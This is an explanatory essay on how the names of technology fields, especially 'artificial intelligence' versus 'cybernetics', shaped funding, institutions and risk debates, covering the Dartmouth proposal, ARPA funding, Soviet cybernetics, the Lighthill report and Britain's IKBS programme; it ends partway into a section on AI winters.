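# How the name of a technology field affects its funding, regulation and risk debate

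## What does a field's name do, and how could anyone tell?

The names "artificial intelligence", "biotechnology" and "nanotechnology" each cover a wide and shifting range of research. People generally promoted these names to get money for new work, gain independence from an older field, or calm the public. Sociologists, historians and economists have since studied whether the names affected funding, regulation and debates about risk. This is hard to establish because a new name tends to appear alongside new budgets and institutions, either of which could explain the same outcome.

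The field of artificial intelligence could have had a different name. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, to pay for a summer's work on networks of artificial neurons, on programming computers to use language, and on how to measure the difficulty of a calculation. They called this work "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). At least two other names were available. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two of the four, were then editing a volume on the theory of automata, abstract machines that follow rules. And in 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had given the name "cybernetics" to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had helped to pay for Wiener's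 work too. An application headed "automata studies" or "cybernetics" could have listed nearly the same topics, but nobody can observe directly how much money it would have raised, or what people would later have feared from the field.

### How a name becomes an umbrella term

The science policy scholars Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, use "umbrella term" for a field name that gathers varied research under one promise to funders and society. Scientists have long used names in a similar way among themselves. In the 1910s and 1920s, for example, supporters of colloid science presented it as the study of a fourth phase of matter and the key to living things. According to Rip and Voß, funders have come to expect since the 1970s that basic research will promise help with some public problem, so a name now has to appeal to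 ministries as well as to other scientists.

At first the term is a fragile proposal, which Rip and Voß compare to a sales pitch. Somebody suggests that several lines of research belong together and could jointly serve some purpose. Most researchers can ignore the suggestion. Through the 1990s, for example, many scientists working at the scale of billionths of a metre were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry, although the word nanotechnology was available.

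The proposal gains force if a coalition forms around it. Scientists watch the political agenda and adjust their plans to it, "definitely in terms of terminology", while policymakers look for promising fields that can justify a research budget. Rip and Voß say that supply and demand "clinch" when both sides find the same phrase useful. For nanotechnology, they date this to 2000, when President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. They concede that people can recognise such a moment only in retrospect, which makes the idea easier to apply to past cases than to test.

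Funding schemes, research centres, journals and training programmes then appear under the new name, and people quarrel about what it includes. By this stage, avoiding the term puts a researcher at some disadvantage. Officials may also keep believing in the promise after it has disappointed them. Rip and Voß cite Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway" of the 1990s, which found that governments whose projects had failed blamed particular circumstances and funded more projects.

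Funders later ask for the benefits the name led them to expect. The Dutch consortium NanoNed, publicly funded from 2003 to 2010, could present its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to frame a large part of its research around energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research related to possible risks. Rip and Voß take this as a sign that an umbrella term first protects scientists and later gives society influence over them. But politicians who wanted value for money might have made the same demands of any large programme, whatever its name.

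Sustainability research, Rip and Voß's other case, never settled on one name. "Global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" all had supporters. Dedicated centres still opened in Japan, Stockholm and Potsdam between 2005 and 2009, so a field can evidently acquire institutions without an agreed name, although Rip and Voß describe the result as fragmented. The lack of an agreed name may not be the cause, because they also point out that sustainability is a global good, so national funders have to act together, whereas a country can support nanotechnology for its own benefit. Rip and Voß disclose that they were active in both fields and received research money from them.

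### Four ways a name could matter

This account combines several effects that should be separated because the evidence for each is different. A name can attract resources. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 with the explicit aim of pursuing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). A name can also determine who counts as part of a field. Eric Drexler promoted nanotechnology in the 1980s as a way to build things atom by atom, but after the American initiative of 2000, mainstream scientists dismissed his programme as science fiction. A name can carry associations of danger or safety, as when American hospitals in the early 1980s dropped "nuclear" from the name of a new kind of body scan because patients connected it with bombs and power stations. Finally, a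 name can become a legal category. In the European Union, a crop that counts as a genetically modified organism needs a safety authorisation that a conventionally bred crop with the same trait does not.

The legal effect of a field's name is the most certain, because an official has to decide whether the category applies before knowing which duties follow. But that effect depends mostly on the definition's scope, meaning the activities, products or systems it covers, and a legislature could attach the same scope to a different word. Funding, membership and fear depend much more on how people react to the word itself.

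These effects can also conflict. A broad name helps raise money for many kinds of research, but it also exposes all of them to alarm about any one of them. Rip and Voß think this is partly why the European Commission began to write of "nanosciences and nanotechnologies" in the plural. The singular had made very different materials look like one thing, which caused trouble once people began to debate their risks and how to regulate them.

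### When one word has two meanings

A name can serve several purposes at once if different audiences understand it differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) starts from polysemy, which means that one word has several related meanings. Most polysemy is innocent, and people manage it without noticing. Strategic polysemy is the use of a word with both a broad everyday sense and a narrow technical one, so that each audience hears the meaning that suits it. If anyone objects to the broad sense, the speaker can claim to have meant the narrow one.

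LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "alignment", which in policy debates suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In technical work it usually refers to something much narrower, such as training a model on a record of people's preferences. A company can therefore announce progress on alignment, let the public assume the broader meaning, and defend the claim using the narrower one. LaCroix and colleagues argue that "artificial intelligence" has had the same kind of gap since 1955, between what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and what the systems do.

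In one passage, LaCroix and colleagues define strategic polysemy by what a speaker intends to communicate. Later they write that it requires no conscious intention to deceive, only that the misleading effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguous word. The looser definition is easier to defend, since plenty of researchers sincerely use these words in the technical sense, but it requires different evidence. A letter or a diary could reveal an intention, but establishing an effect requires finding out what the different audiences understood. LaCroix and colleagues argue mainly from examples of published usage.

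A strategically polysemous word has several fairly definite meanings, and the speaker benefits from having all of them available. It differs from what political theorists, following Ernesto Laclau, call an empty signifier, a word whose meaning has become so indeterminate that groups with quite different demands can unite behind it. Suchman's (2023) account in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* is closer to the empty signifier. It describes people treating AI as one stable thing, which enables further investment. In a passage that Downes quotes, Suchman calls this a "strategic vagueness" that serves the promoters of AI. If "AI" is polysemous, an engineer and a government minister should each be able to explain what it means, and their explanations should differ. If it is empty, neither should be able to say much about what it means.

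Researchers can get a similar result with two terms instead of one. *AI is my big, strong friend* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Kate Crawford's observation in *Atlas of AI* that "AI" appears more in marketing and "machine learning" more in the technical literature.

### The case that names are only effects

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that names have much effect. The sceptic thinks the money and the fears come first, and people then choose names to suit them. If so, names would correlate with funding even if no funder cared about names.

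Scientists do choose words this way. In 2008 Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* described applicants who presented genomics as "disease research", or who suggested applications to cancer when the link was tangential. Words can also fall out of favour. The BMJ Group reports that language related to diversity fell by 25%, in relative terms, in the abstracts of new grants from the US National Institutes of Health between January 2024 and June 2025. News reports indicate that federal agencies had recently discouraged such language. Applicants may have changed their words or their topics, or the agency may have picked different projects, but in each case the wording of new grants shifted in line with the funder's preferences.

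A field's research may hardly change when its name does. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that when AI fell out of fashion, work on its practical problems continued, often without the name. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a nanoscientist recalls social scientists asking whether "nanoscientists" would go back to being chemists and physicists if the nanotechnology money dried up. The nanoscientist's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work yet again.

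Success then makes a field's name look better than it was. Once a field prospers, its supporters claim earlier work as part of it. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1986. Rip and Voß point out that neither the press release nor the inventors' lecture mentioned nanotechnology, yet the prize now appears among the highlights of nanotechnology's history. Colloid science made an equally grand promise and declined, but few people draw a lesson about names from it. Anyone who studies only the surviving fields will conclude that their names were good.

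Rip and Voß raise a version of this objection themselves when they ask whether umbrella terms merely reflect the latest fashion in science funding. They answer that the organisations and working relationships built under a name will outlast the name. The sceptic can reply that funding made these possible, and could have done so under another name.

However, the sceptic's own evidence suggests that a name may also affect funding. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, has started to write "weather extremes" in grant proposals. In Government Executive (2026), Ford says that proposals which are obviously about climate change get through "with no problem" if they avoid the phrase. The applicant's wording plainly follows the funder's wishes. But if a proposal succeeds without the phrase and would have failed with it, the wording also affects who gets funded. Ford describes only the successes,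 so we don't know whether those proposals would have failed with the phrase. Still, the example shows that the two views are less opposed than they look, because a name can result from what funders want and also affect what a particular applicant receives, while the research stays the same.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

The ideal test of a name's effect would be a case in which only the name changes. When work or an institution is renamed, something else has usually changed too, even in apparent cases of relabelling, where something existing gets a new name without a matching change in substance.

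Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is an example of a technology that dropped "nuclear" from its name. The scanner measures how the nuclei of hydrogen atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field, a phenomenon physicists had called nuclear magnetic resonance since the 1930s. Joyce (2006) interviewed four of the scanner's developers and traced the name change in *From Numbers to Pictures*. The machines entered American hospitals soon after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Prospective patients and people who lived near hospitals were wary of them, so doctors and administrators promoted the new name, and the rest of the world quickly adopted it. MRI became a standard medical tool, and the new name may have helped.

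But in the same years radiologists gained control of the scanners. Developers replaced the coloured images and printed numbers of the early machines with the grey pictures that radiologists knew how to read. Much the same had happened to the numbers on the CT scanner, an X-ray machine with no "nuclear" in its name. Joyce's interviews are good evidence that fear caused the renaming, which is what the sceptic would expect. Showing that the renaming then reduced the fear would require figures on how many patients refused a scan before and after it, and ideally a comparison with hospitals that kept the old name. The new name has not cleared up every misunderstanding. An opinion article in InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical publication, raises concerns about patients who still believe that MRI is radiation.

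Company name changes allow a tighter comparison. In an event study, economists measure how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement. A window of a few days rules out many slower causes, but investors may still read the new name as news about what the company plans to do.

Random assignment deals with rival causes much better. In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a survey sample get the same question with different wording, for instance "nuclear magnetic resonance" in one half and "magnetic resonance imaging" in the other. The two halves differ only by chance, so if the gap between their average answers is larger than chance would produce, the wording caused it. But the two groups may not picture the same thing. If respondents take "biotechnology" to mean medicines and "genetic modification" to mean food, the groups are judging different products, and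 the experiment has varied more than a name. A change in how worried people say they are may not change a budget or a vote either. And if the experiment finds no difference, the name could still matter outside it, because respondents see the word only once, without the institutions and arguments that build up around a name over years.

Comparing countries can capture those slower effects. Britain had a National Initiative on Nanotechnology from 1986. Rip and Voß, drawing on Frank van der Most's research, report that it failed to interest industry and that little else happened in the field there until the end of the 1990s. The American initiative of 2000 used the same word and set off a race among governments to fund the field. The word alone was therefore not enough, though the Americans might have raised less under a different one. But the two initiatives also began fourteen years apart,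 and the American one had the backing of a president and many federal agencies. Countries can't be compared as separate cases after 2000, because other governments were responding to the United States.

Archives also preserve what decision-makers wrote at the time. In November 1955 Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation replied to McCarthy about "this new field of mathematical models for thought", which Morison's colleagues found hard to grasp clearly. The foundation offered $7,500 of the $13,500 that McCarthy had requested. Nothing in the passage that the Rockefeller Archive Center reproduces suggests that the words "artificial intelligence" had won Morison over, and the foundation's earlier support for Wiener gives some reason to doubt that "cybernetics" would have put it off. This evidence is far from conclusive, because a striking name might have persuaded someone to read the proposal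 without being mentioned in the reply, and officials write such letters partly to justify themselves. Recollections are even less reliable. *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which McCarthy wrote from memory, gives the sum requested as $15,000.

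## Why was the field called artificial intelligence rather than cybernetics?

John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" and later explained the choice at least three times: in notes from 1987, in a book review from about 1989 and in an interview in 2007. He variously said that he wanted a bold name after a modest one had disappointed him, that he wanted to keep away from Norbert Wiener, and that he simply needed something to write on a proposal. All three explanations are recollections from more than thirty years after the event, so his reasons are harder to establish than the alternatives he turned down.

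### What each name committed its users to

The word "cybernetics" was tied to Wiener's theory, whose central idea was feedback. A thermostat, an anti-aircraft gun and an animal reaching for food all compare their current state with a target and correct the difference. From 1946 to 1953 the Macy Foundation sponsored conferences in New York on feedback in biological and social systems, and the organisers adopted Wiener's word after his book appeared in 1948. A researcher who used the word was joining a movement that already had a founder, a central mechanism and an interest in brains and societies as well as machines.

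In 1956, McCarthy and Claude Shannon published a volume of papers titled *Automata Studies*, a much less ambitious name than "artificial intelligence". According to McCarthy's notes, *The Dartmouth Conference*, Shannon wanted a modest title to avoid seeming arrogant, and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy had hoped for papers about intelligent machines, but several contributors wrote only about automata.

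Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing". With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Their phrase describes what both the program and a person working on the same proof do, without implying that either is intelligent. A term that covered both suited Newell and Simon because they also studied human thought.

"Artificial intelligence" names a goal and leaves the method open. The 1955 proposal could therefore include networks of artificial neurons, which cyberneticians already studied, alongside computer programs and the use of randomness. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this left room for many topics and approaches. The name also let outsiders judge the field against a goal that nobody yet knew how to reach.

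### McCarthy's reasons

In the 1987 notes, McCarthy blames Shannon's modest title for the kind of papers it drew. Many of them "seemed pedestrian", so for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He meant the name to make clear to other scientists what they would be working on.

McCarthy wrote that one reason for the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided. He also did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. McCarthy gave these reasons in a 1989 draft of his review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*.

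The version in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) is much plainer: "I had to call it something, so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence'". McCarthy also vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before, and he may have. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* notes that the four proposers used it without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new. A reader of that post found it in a 1951 science-fiction story, where it describes a robot as intelligent as a human.

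These reasons are compatible, but the one about Wiener needs qualification, because McCarthy did not avoid Wiener's colleagues. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on the Rockefeller Foundation's file and the participants' notes, McCarthy and Shannon suggested inviting the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby when they met the foundation's Robert Morison in June 1955. Ashby came, and so did Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences, and Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener during the war. On July 23, 1956, Ashby gave a talk on the homeostat, a machine that rewired itself until it became stable, and mentioned a new book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Wiener appears on one participant's list of people who attended or might have been interested, but not on Ray Solomonoff's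 list of those who actually came.

The two groups had also met before. In March 1955 McCulloch shared a panel with Nathaniel Rochester, who signed the Dartmouth proposal that summer. According to History of Information, the panel's subject was *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*, which mentions neither cybernetics nor artificial intelligence.

In 1955 the new name separated McCarthy from Wiener and from the word "cybernetics", but hardly from the other people who used that word. Haigh places the firmer boundary in the 1960s, when the leaders of AI excluded some of the topics and approaches that the field had inherited from cybernetics and automata studies. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, observes that Pamela McCorduck's well-known history treats the rejection of cybernetics as fundamental to AI. McCorduck relied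 heavily on interviews with the founders, and Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, warns that insiders have written most accounts of the field. McCarthy described escaping from cybernetics after his side had won, and he may have remembered the break as cleaner than it was. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, draws on unpublished archives and calls the relationships among cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s "complex".

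### What the Rockefeller Foundation paid for

In *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh calls artificial intelligence an intellectual brand that its inventors created to win funding for a summer workshop. The name's first appearance in a request for money fits this account, but the negotiations over that request support it less.

Solomonoff reports that McCarthy first approached the foundation in February 1955. At the June meeting, Morison was already very unsure that money would be available for such a visionary project. The written proposal followed at the start of September, with a two-month budget that included $8,600 for salaries. Morison offered little more than half of the total budget, for five weeks. In his reply, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, he called this "a modest gamble" and reported "a great deal of hesitancy" about risking a substantial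 sum. He was thus doubtful both before and after reading the proposal. But McCarthy may have used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in conversation before June, in which case one cannot tell from Morison's doubts on the two occasions whether the name affected him.

The proposers also had a personal connection to the foundation. Warren Weaver, who directed its natural sciences programme, had published *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* with Shannon in 1949, and McCarthy thought Shannon had suggested applying there. Weaver's support was restrained, and he left the decision to Morison. Still, the foundation would probably have given a proposal with Shannon's name on it a careful reading under any title.

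The size of the grant may not have mattered much. McCarthy doubted that the participants spent all of it. The money was confirmed only in December, after most people had made summer plans, and almost everyone came for a short visit.

### Did the name bring in military money?

McCarthy believed the name helped later. In the spring of 1958 he and Marvin Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare", and McCarthy counted this among the effects of Dartmouth.

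A detail in the 2007 interview weakens the example. McCarthy asked Wiesner for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch, and Wiesner asked whether he would also like six graduate students. Wiesner had promised to support six mathematics students from a large contract with the armed services and did not know what to do with them, so he might have welcomed a project with almost any name.

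Much larger sums came in the 1960s from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Haigh's slides on the history of AI as a brand, ARPA was the biggest funder of computing projects in that decade. In the review that contains the remark about Wiener, McCarthy credits this support to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and to the fact that ARPA had new money when AI researchers were ready to ask for it. He does not mention the field's name. Around 1960 Licklider argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the basic science they depended on, and ARPA responded by offering him an office and a budget. Licklider and his successors counted AI among the relevant areas, and they hardly consulted the scientific establishment. McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed the approval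 of committees of physicists, psychologists and engineers.

A name presumably helps a proposal most when strangers have to judge it, and Licklider already knew McCarthy. Both had worked at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, where McCarthy interested Licklider in time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once.

At MIT, Licklider used ARPA's money to start a time-sharing project and wanted McCarthy to run it, but found that McCarthy had left for Stanford. The project became Project MAC, which stood for both "multiple access computer" and "machine-aided cognition", and Minsky's AI group got much of its support through it. At Stanford, McCarthy asked Licklider for money to work on AI and got what he remembered as a fairly moderate grant. He got a much larger contract after Licklider had left and he had decided to build robots that could see. According to the biographical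 memoir *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, ARPA's increased support included a million-dollar computer facility.

McCarthy's (1965) *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, held in the Stanford archives, shows that at least one request from this period used the words "artificial intelligence". The name evidently did not stop him from getting ARPA's money, but it was not necessary either, since the agency supported the same kind of research at MIT through a programme that was not named after AI. ARPA also did not look closely at paperwork. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider, once told McCarthy that he was the only contractor who had never submitted a quarterly progress report.

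A distinct name may still have had an indirect effect, by helping McCarthy and Minsky recruit students or helping Licklider explain the spending to his superiors. The surviving accounts from McCarthy's side do not establish whether it did, and ARPA's internal correspondence would be better evidence.

### Why cybernetics faded in the United States

If the name did little for AI's budget, Wiener's politics may be one reason cybernetics lost ground. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ronald Kline's history of cybernetics, describes Wiener's pacifism and his refusal of military funding. This refusal cut him off from the main source of money for American computing. McCarthy accepted military funding and still defended it when Stanford students protested against it in the late 1960s.

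But other cyberneticians did not share Wiener's refusal, and the word "cybernetics" did not deter the military. Heinz von Foerster ran a cybernetics laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958, funded largely by the Navy and the Air Force. In the early 1960s American officials worried about a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, and the CIA helped found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964.

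In 1952 Wiener also broke abruptly with McCulloch, his most important ally, just as McCulloch and several younger colleagues were settling at MIT (Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, 2005). The two leading figures of cybernetics in America stopped working together a few years before Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the three laboratories that would train much of the next generation in AI. This looks like a more important cause than any difference between the two names, because a field depends on students, who need somewhere to study it.

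The breadth of cybernetics is harder to assess as a reason for the choice of name. Technology and Society, which also reviewed Kline's book, reports that social scientists took up cybernetics in ways that Wiener eventually disapproved of, and it summarizes the field's course as a "craze" in the 1950s followed by a "crisis". A subject that covered thermostats, nervous systems and whole societies did not fit obviously into any university department. Yet breadth also makes an umbrella term useful, and AI was broad in 1955 too. But the founders of AI soon narrowed their field to programs that manipulate symbols, as universities were opening departments of computer science. Newell later recalled, in a passage that Haigh quotes, that "the continuous-system folks ended up in electrical-engineering departments" while the AI researchers went to computer science.

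AI also drifted away from operations research, the mathematical study of management decisions, even though no one was trying to avoid a dominant figure in that field. Mirowski quotes Simon as saying that the two fields separated after about 1960 and that students of one were largely unfamiliar with the other's methods. Separate training may also explain much of the split from cybernetics.

Computer science laboratories were using the word "cybernetics" less in the 1960s, but *Man and Machine in the 1960s* finds that its ideas became more popular with general readers in that decade, partly because many people read Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

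### The same word in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union offers a useful comparison because the politics around the word "cybernetics" were different there. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a reactionary American pseudoscience, while engineers built computers for the military and avoided the word.

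Manion notes in *Machine Intelligence is not Artificial* that cybernetics gained ground after Stalin died in 1953 and eventually became prominent. Gerovitch describes how this happened. In 1955 a group that included the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov defended it in the main Soviet philosophy journal. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. Researchers in mathematical economics and structural linguistics, both of which had been politically suspect, could work under its protection. Geneticists, whose subject Trofim Lysenko and his supporters had suppressed, could do the same by describing heredity as the transmission of information.

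In the Soviet Union, the word "cybernetics" went from endangering the people who used it to protecting them within about ten years, though its literal meaning changed much less than its political standing. This suggests that whether a field's name attracts or repels support depends on who is judging it and what they associate with it at the time. Choosing "artificial intelligence" may have been sensible for McCarthy, a young mathematician in New Hampshire in 1955, but a Soviet geneticist in 1960 had good reason to choose "cybernetics".

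In the Soviet Union, a geneticist could gain real protection by adopting the vocabulary of cybernetics, even if the research stayed much the same. The choice of name probably had a larger effect there than it could have had for McCarthy, because the Soviet state could make a word compulsory or dangerous in a way that no American funder could.

### What became of Wiener's warnings

Wiener made the social dangers of automation a central theme. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look mild. In a 1960 *Science* article, he warned that people might be unable to interfere in time with a fast machine, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

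The Dartmouth proposal raises no concerns comparable to Wiener's. McCarthy and his colleagues listed self-improvement among their seven topics and thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but they treated this only as a problem worth studying. The new name may have cut the field off from Wiener's concerns. A student of artificial intelligence had no particular obligation to read Wiener, and McCarthy had said that he did not want to argue with him.

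Others did argue with him. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play checkers and had visited Dartmouth in 1956, published a rebuttal in *Science* later in 1960, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, one of the main centres of AI research, attacked the field's ambitions. The separate name did not keep such criticism out of the field. If early AI researchers gave it little attention, their dependence on military money and their interest in getting programs to work are at least as likely as the name to explain why.

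The name may have changed which fears came to mind. "Cybernetics" suggested control, and Wiener worried about factories and weapons that ran themselves. "Artificial intelligence" suggests a rival to the human mind, as in the 1951 story about the robot. Such fear could be bad for business. In the 2007 interview, McCarthy recalled that IBM had replaced "computer" with "data processing machines" because the new term frightened customers less, and that it abandoned AI research in 1959. He linked the two decisions, but he cited no IBM document and had been close to the people who lost out.

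Keeping the name "cybernetics" would not have guaranteed that people heeded Wiener's warnings. Soviet officials adopted the term enthusiastically, and in 1961 Berg's council began a series of volumes called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The officials wanted cybernetics for planning and automation, and treated the unemployment Wiener had predicted as a problem for capitalists.

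## What happened to the name when AI disappointed its funders?

The breadth that had made "artificial intelligence" a convenient name in 1955 became a weakness in Britain in 1972. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications under that name from engineers, mathematicians and biologists. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* in 1973. He concluded that the name covered two separate subjects and a weak link between them.

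### Lighthill's case against a single field

Lighthill sorted the research by its long-term purpose. His category A, "advanced automation", covered machines that would replace people at specific tasks, such as reading print or working out the structure of a molecule. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and respectable results, but had less in common with each other than automation had with control engineering, or the models had with neurobiology and psychology. Shared terms such as "learning" and "pattern recognition" might make the two seem more alike than they were.

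Category B was the "bridge", which Lighthill identified with building robots. It included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table, and so mimicked human abilities without doing useful work or explaining the brain. He wrote that the case for a coherent field "depends critically" on this category, and its results had disappointed people most. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows far faster than its store of knowledge. The programs that worked did so because people had built detailed knowledge of a narrow subject into them. Lighthill therefore expected the field to split over the next 25 years. Automation and brain modelling would join the disciplines they served, while the bridge would lose prestige and then funding.

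The name helped bring about this review. Lighthill explains in his introduction that the council wanted a general view because so many applications from different disciplines came under one description. If the automation projects and the brain models had arrived under separate names, separate committees might have judged them, and nobody would have asked whether robots justified treating them together. But the council also had to consider buying an American computer. Researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for one, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online edition of the survey and the replies to it, and they would have wanted it whatever they called their work.

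### Other names for the same work

The council published the replies in the same volume, and several respondents proposed new names. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, suggested that B should stand for "basic" research, remarking that this denoted the same work with a different connotation. Sutherland argued that basic AI had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Calling all of this work robotics extended the alleged stigma of robots to research on language and vision.

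Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, preferred "intelligence theory". He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test ideas in aerodynamics. Nobody would call building wind tunnels the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, agreed with much of the survey but thought the scientific value of AI lay in "cognitive science", a name later used by departments and journals.

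Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely sided with Lighthill and called the term "artificial intelligence" "a rather pernicious label". He objected that it was too vague for a funder to have a policy on, so a council that turned against AI would penalise sound projects and one that favoured it would waste money on poor ones.

McCarthy complained in his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, that the three categories left no room for what AI researchers mainly did, or should do, which was to study information and problem solving independently of any application and of how animals or people do it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If McCarthy was right, the field had a subject of its own and didn't need a bridge. But he also admitted that AI's practical contributions had been mostly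 peripheral to its central ideas. No comprehensive review of the field existed, which he suspected was because people in the field were confused about its main achievements, so an outsider could reasonably doubt that it was one subject.

### Did the survey cause the cuts?

Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) recalls that his group lost its robot project, FREDDY, in February 1973 and that most of the scientists who lost their posts found new ones overseas. Michie was not a neutral witness, and his account of one detail changed. In his 1973 reply he implied that Lighthill had never asked to see the Edinburgh robot. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see it but had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

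Michie supplies the best evidence that the survey itself did damage. In June 1972 the council's own computing committee had recommended more support for machine intelligence, so funding might have grown if Lighthill had not intervened. However, the historian Jon Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the council steered this apparently independent survey at the outset. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. If Agar is right, some of the doubt about AI existed before the survey, and the survey gave the council a respectable way to express it.

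The name alone can't explain the cuts. Haigh argues in an article on the supposed "first AI winter" that the American AI community grew steadily during the 1970s, under the same name and with many of the same disappointments. Americans could seek funding from military as well as civilian agencies, while British researchers depended heavily on one civilian council. In Britain, the shared name probably let poor results in robotics count against everyone who used it.

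### Intelligent knowledge-based systems

Funding returned in Britain in the 1980s, after Japan announced an ambitious programme to build "fifth generation" computers. The British government responded with the Alvey programme, five years of joint research by companies and universities. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1988) lists "intelligent knowledge-based systems" first among the programme's four main areas. This phrase, usually shortened to IKBS, covered much of what researchers elsewhere called AI.

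According to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), leading AI academics invented the phrase to avoid both the taint of Lighthill's verdict and the term "expert systems", a looser label then used for programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists. Michie agrees that the programme scrupulously avoided the term "artificial intelligence", but attributes this to officials and to advisers from outside the field. Whoever chose the phrase evidently thought that calling the work "artificial intelligence" would do harm.

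The new name seems to have helped some of the research get funded. IKBS included computer vision and natural language, both of which Lighthill had put in the discredited "bridge" category. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a 1989 journal column, reports that the consultant Erik Arnold evaluated the IKBS programme and judged it a big success in reviving British AI. By the time of the Japanese announcement, probably only one university department in the country could do such research, so the new name came too late to protect most of what had existed in 1973. It may have helped to rebuild the field, but fear of Japan was a strong reason to spend money anyway. Alvey also funded microchips and software engineering, whose names had not been discredited.

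The new name was also narrower, because "knowledge-based" describes a method. Michie complains that machine learning, in which a program works out rules from examples, did not fit easily under IKBS. Many developers instead built expert systems by interviewing specialists, who often cannot explain their own skills. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in seconds but takes minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard. Companies working outside the programme had more success by inferring rules from experts' recorded decisions. One of them, Brainware, built a system of more than 30,000 rules this way and installed it for Siemens.

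Michie had promoted rule inference himself, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. He also says that Japan's programme made the same mistake, although no Lighthill survey had damaged the field's reputation there. The name may have made the mistake easier to defend in Britain, but it was not the only cause.

Outside the universities, the new term needed explaining. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which advised companies on computing, reported that no topic in the field confused managers more than "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Its own case studies from the United States, Britain and France called the products expert systems.

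### Avoiding the name after the 1980s

Expert systems were commercially fashionable for much of the 1980s, and then the market shrank. Martin Lam, replying to Michie and others in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, cited a July 1990 Wall Street Journal report about slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. People in the field call such a collapse of funding and interest an "AI winter".

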